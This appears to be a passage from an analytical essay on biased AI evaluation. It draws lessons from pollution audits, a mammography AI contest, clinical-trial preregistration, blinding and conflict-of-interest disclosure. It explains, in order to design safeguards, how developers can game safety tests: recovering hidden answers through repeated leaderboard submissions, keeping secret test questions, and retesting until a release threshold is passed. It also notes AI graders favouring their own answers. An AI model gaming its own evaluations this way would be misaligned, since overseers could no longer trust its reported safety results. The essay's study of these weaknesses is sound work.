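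The small number of AI audits also makes occasional backchecks a weaker threat. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance that a busy team would escape altogether was

0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5%

An evaluator that assessed three AI models a year would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of going the year without a check. To bring this down to 3.5%, the second team would have to check about two-thirds of audits. That would be expensive, though perhaps not compared with the cost of developing the models. In Gujarat, the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant, against a rough estimate of $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

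Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, whereas most governments can't yet punish AI developers over a bad audit. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no audit report in a given year, and the most polluting plants may have been the most likely not to submit one. Under a voluntary scheme for AI, the developers with the most to hide could also choose not to submit audits.

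## Hidden test data, preregistration, blinding and disclosure

Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator usually requires a law. Some easier measures leave the developer in charge but limit its choices. An outside body can hold the test data, the developer can commit to its main outcome measure before it has results, and the people who grade those results can work without knowing whose they are. A regulator can also require the developer to declare its interest so that readers know about it, though this doesn't limit the developer's choices. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from medicine and psychology.

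### Keeping the test data hidden

A developer that never sees the test patients can't pick them, train on them or drop the difficult ones. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest that worked this way, the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge of 2016 and 2017. The organisers kept 144,231 breast screening examinations from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system, behind a firewall. Teams sent in software that trained and ran on the organisers' cloud computers, and no team member saw any of the images.

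The organisers split the data at random, using half for training, 20% for a public leaderboard and 30% for a final test. They also ran the best 20 algorithms on 166,578 examinations from Sweden that were not used in training.

The median AUROC among the 31 teams in the final test was 0.61, and the best was 0.86. To find as many cancers as Kaiser's radiologists did, the best algorithm would have wrongly flagged about 31% of women without cancer. American radiologists recall 9% to 10% of the women they screen. The organisers chose this comparison, which a company reporting on its own product could have left out.

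The winning algorithm also did best in Sweden, with an AUROC of 0.90, and the other algorithms finished in almost the same order as before (a correlation of 0.98). Its score didn't fall on fresh data, unlike those of most radiology algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed. The Swedish cancers may have been easier to see, because 87% were invasive, compared with 71% in the American final test. But an algorithm that had learned only the quirks of Kaiser's records would have ranked lower in Sweden.

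A test with hidden data can still measure the wrong thing. The organisers counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months, so an algorithm that spotted a tumour doctors found after 18 months was marked as raising a false alarm. Developers can also stay away or drop out, and three-quarters of the 126 teams that began the contest never entered the final test.

Test questions are harder to keep secret from the developers of general-purpose AI. The DREAM challenge ran the software where the data was held, but the leading AI companies rarely let their best models leave their own computers. An outside tester usually has to send its questions to the company's servers, where the company could keep them. OpenAI saw most of the FrontierMath problems by agreement, but even without such an agreement, a company receives the questions in any secret test run on its own machines. Testers can ask the company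 to promise to delete them, or write new questions for each model, which is expensive.

### How repeated submissions leak the answers

A developer that never sees the test data still learns a little about them from every score it gets back. In the simplest case, it submits several versions and quotes the highest score. DREAM's leaderboard data included about 190 women with cancer, which gives an AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.02. A team that submitted nine equally good versions could therefore gain up to 0.03 by luck.

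An entrant can learn more by combining scores. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the entrant knows nothing about the subject. It submits 100 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores close to 500, but some score 510 and others 490. The entrant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 500, so that all 100 sheets are now slightly better than chance. It then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the share it gets right is about

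Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

where Φ is the same bell-curve probability as in the best-of-ten calculation. For 100 submissions this comes to 60%, although the entrant would get only 50% on new questions. For nine submissions it is 53%. Real developers don't submit random answers, but they do keep changes that raise the score and discard changes that lower it, which has a similar effect.

Organisers can limit the leak by capping submissions and by ranking entrants on data that nobody has practised on. DREAM did both. It scored at most nine submissions per team on the leaderboard, and *Reproducible biomedical benchmarking in the cloud* reports 310 models from 57 teams, an average of about 5.4 each. The final test used data from different women, so what a team had learned from the leaderboard was of little use. Chatbot Arena had neither safeguard when Meta tested its private variants of Llama 4.

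### Naming the main outcome in advance

A developer with no access to the test data can still choose which result to feature after seeing the results. Preregistration removes that choice by having researchers publicly record their main outcome, and often their planned analysis, before they have results. Anyone can then compare the plan with the published paper.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had been registered in advance, only two (8%) did.

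The registered trials provide some evidence that registration mattered. In 12 of the 25, a heart-related outcome other than the main one improved significantly. If the researchers had been able to choose their main outcome at the end, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

However, registration arrived at the same time as other changes, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some rival explanations. Placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods. Companies helped fund or supplied drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more common. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, compared with a minority before.

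The outcomes measured also changed. By a rough count from the paper's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured a stand-in for disease, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones. This doesn't explain the fall, because it is just as steep among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. Seven of 14 such trials found a benefit before 2000, compared with one of 21 afterwards.

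Results on deaths from all causes are harder to explain by selective reporting, because researchers can't easily redefine death. Five of the 24 earlier trials with figures on deaths found a significant reduction, and at most one of the 25 later trials did. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that part of the fall in positive results came from later treatments working less well.

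The drop from 57% to 8% probably overstates what registration achieves. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug, even after adjusting for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. That may be because companies registered their most promising trials first. Registration also does little unless somebody checks the paper against the plan.

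### Publication before the results are known

A registered report goes further than preregistration. Before anyone knows the result, reviewers judge the question and the method, and the journal decides whether to publish. Researchers therefore don't need a positive finding to get published, and the journal can't reject a negative one as uninteresting.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports they found in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

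The hypotheses may have differed. Researchers have more reason to choose a registered report when they doubt that an idea will work, because the journal will publish the result either way. They also use the format to repeat earlier studies, sometimes because they suspect the original finding was wrong. Both practices would lower the share of positive results without any change in honesty.

Different hypotheses can't fully explain the 96%, though. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true and every study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, which is higher than in most psychology experiments, only 90% of the results would be positive. At least some of the 96% must therefore be due to unpublished failures or flexible analysis, as Scheel and colleagues suspect.

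Neither preregistration nor a registered report stops a developer from choosing an easy test. A company could preregister a comparison between its model and a weak competitor, then follow the plan exactly. Reviewers of a registered report can object to the plan, but no one reviews a plan that a company files on its own. For AI safety tests, a government institute could take the journal's role by approving the plan and promising to publish the outcome.

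### Assessors who don't know which patient had the treatment

Blinding removes another choice, how generously to judge each case. According to Moustgaard (2020), about 60% of clinical trials use it in some form. The clearest evidence of its effect comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome, because nothing else differs.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average when the outcome required judgment. They produced this large bias by misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients. For example, blinded assessors might decide that treatment failed in 15 of 100 treated patients and 20 of 100 untreated ones. The odds ratio for failure is

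(15/85) / (20/80) ≈ 0.71

If assessors who know who had the treatment count five of those 15 failures as successes, the ratio falls to

(10/90) / (20/80) ≈ 0.44

That exaggerates the effect by 37%, although the two sets of assessors agree on 195 of the 200 patients. High agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that a result is unbiased.

The average effect of blinding depends heavily on the kind of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found no difference between trials with and without blinded assessors when it combined objective outcomes, such as death, with subjective ones. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between trials. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that blinding assessors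 made no difference on average to estimates of side effects across 858 trials, even for subjective harms.

In trials of blood cancer treatments, hospital investigators know which drug a patient got, while a central panel often reviews the same cases blind. Tang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review*, found that the two agreed on whether the drug significantly slowed the disease in all 33 trial comparisons where that was the main outcome. In trials with a comparison group, investigators counted more patients as responding to treatment than the panel did, but they did so in both groups, so the estimated benefit hardly changed. Tang and colleagues conclude that blinded panels add little in these diseases. Some of the researchers work for Pfizer, which would save money if regulators stopped requiring such panels.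 But many of these cases are decided by blood tests, which leave less room for judgment than scans do.

A company testing an AI model often reports a failure rate with nothing to compare it to, so a grader's generosity wouldn't cancel out. A few misjudgments also matter more when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a dangerous answer and a grader excuses three of them, the reported failure rate falls by 30%, even though the grader misjudged only 0.3% of the conversations.

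In blind grading of AI output, graders would not know which model wrote an answer, which company made the model, or whether the answer came before or after an attempted fix. The tester would mix answers from several models in random order and remove names and other identifying details. The tester could also include answers with known faults to measure how many the graders miss. Human graders may still recognise a model by its style. Blinding is less effective with AI graders, which favoured their own unnamed answers in the study by Ansari and colleagues.

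### Advisers who admit a conflict

Disclosure is the least demanding remedy, and it can make advice worse. In the best-known experiment, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, students estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw for about ten seconds from a metre away. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The second group had a conflict of interest, and the experimenters told only some of the people they advised. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages for jars worth $18.16 on average:

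| | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate after advice | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Typical error of the estimate | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the amount by which conflicted advisers exaggerated their own private estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough.

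Students tended to undervalue the jars, which complicates the result. Inflated advice raised their average estimate to almost exactly the right figure, and disclosure made the estimates worse by scattering them more widely. Cain acknowledges this weakness and describes a second experiment with 261 people, in which advisers suggested sale prices for houses. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it, compared with about $204,500 from advisers with no conflict.

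Disclosure works much better when advisers can refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked people to estimate the number of filled dots in a grid, with help from an adviser who knew the answer. When advisers could not refuse a pay scheme that rewarded high estimates, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers could refuse the scheme. Without disclosure 63% accepted it, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure reduced average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8 and raised the share of people who got the answer right from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary.

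Other researchers have reported benefits when advisers can build a reputation or face punishment for bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, because advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and feedback exposed anyone who went outside it. A doctor with an honest but biased opinion is much harder to catch. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is sound, and it applies to AI safety, where the right answer is often uncertain. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect and still warn that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse. The original team was more cautious than some later summaries of its work, and says in a passage quoted in Decision Science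 News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* that it doesn't believe disclosure always hurts the people who receive advice.

These were small games for a few dollars, mostly played by strangers, so we can't use them to predict how a company will behave. They do suggest that disclosure is most likely to help when the conflict of interest can be avoided. An AI developer can't avoid having an interest in its own model, and readers who learn that it ran the tests itself still don't know how much to subtract from the score. An outside evaluator can refuse shares, consulting fees or a job offer, and is more likely to do so if it would have to publish them. The evidence is therefore better for making evaluators declare their ties, as Brundage and colleagues propose, than for a declaration by the developer.

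### Release thresholds fixed in advance

AI companies use something like preregistration when they say beforehand which test results would require stronger safeguards or delay a release. Nobody appears to have measured whether such thresholds, or preregistered safety tests in general, make companies' conclusions less favourable to themselves. Measuring this would require comparing similar evaluations with and without a fixed plan, and companies publish too little about their plans for outsiders to do so.

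A threshold doesn't bind anyone by itself. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device even though it had missed its target, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had reached the "Critical" level. But the thresholds did let outsiders see both results.

A useful threshold also has to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a company promises to release a model only if it gives no dangerous answer in 300 test conversations. A model that fails in 1% of conversations would pass with probability

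0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

which is a reasonably strict test. But if the company can make a small change that doesn't fix the fault and test again on 300 new conversations, the model's chance of passing at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.951⁵ ≈ 22%

In ten attempts it is about 39%. The company could truthfully report that the released version had passed the test it announced in advance. Outsiders could judge that result only if the company had also promised to publish every attempt.
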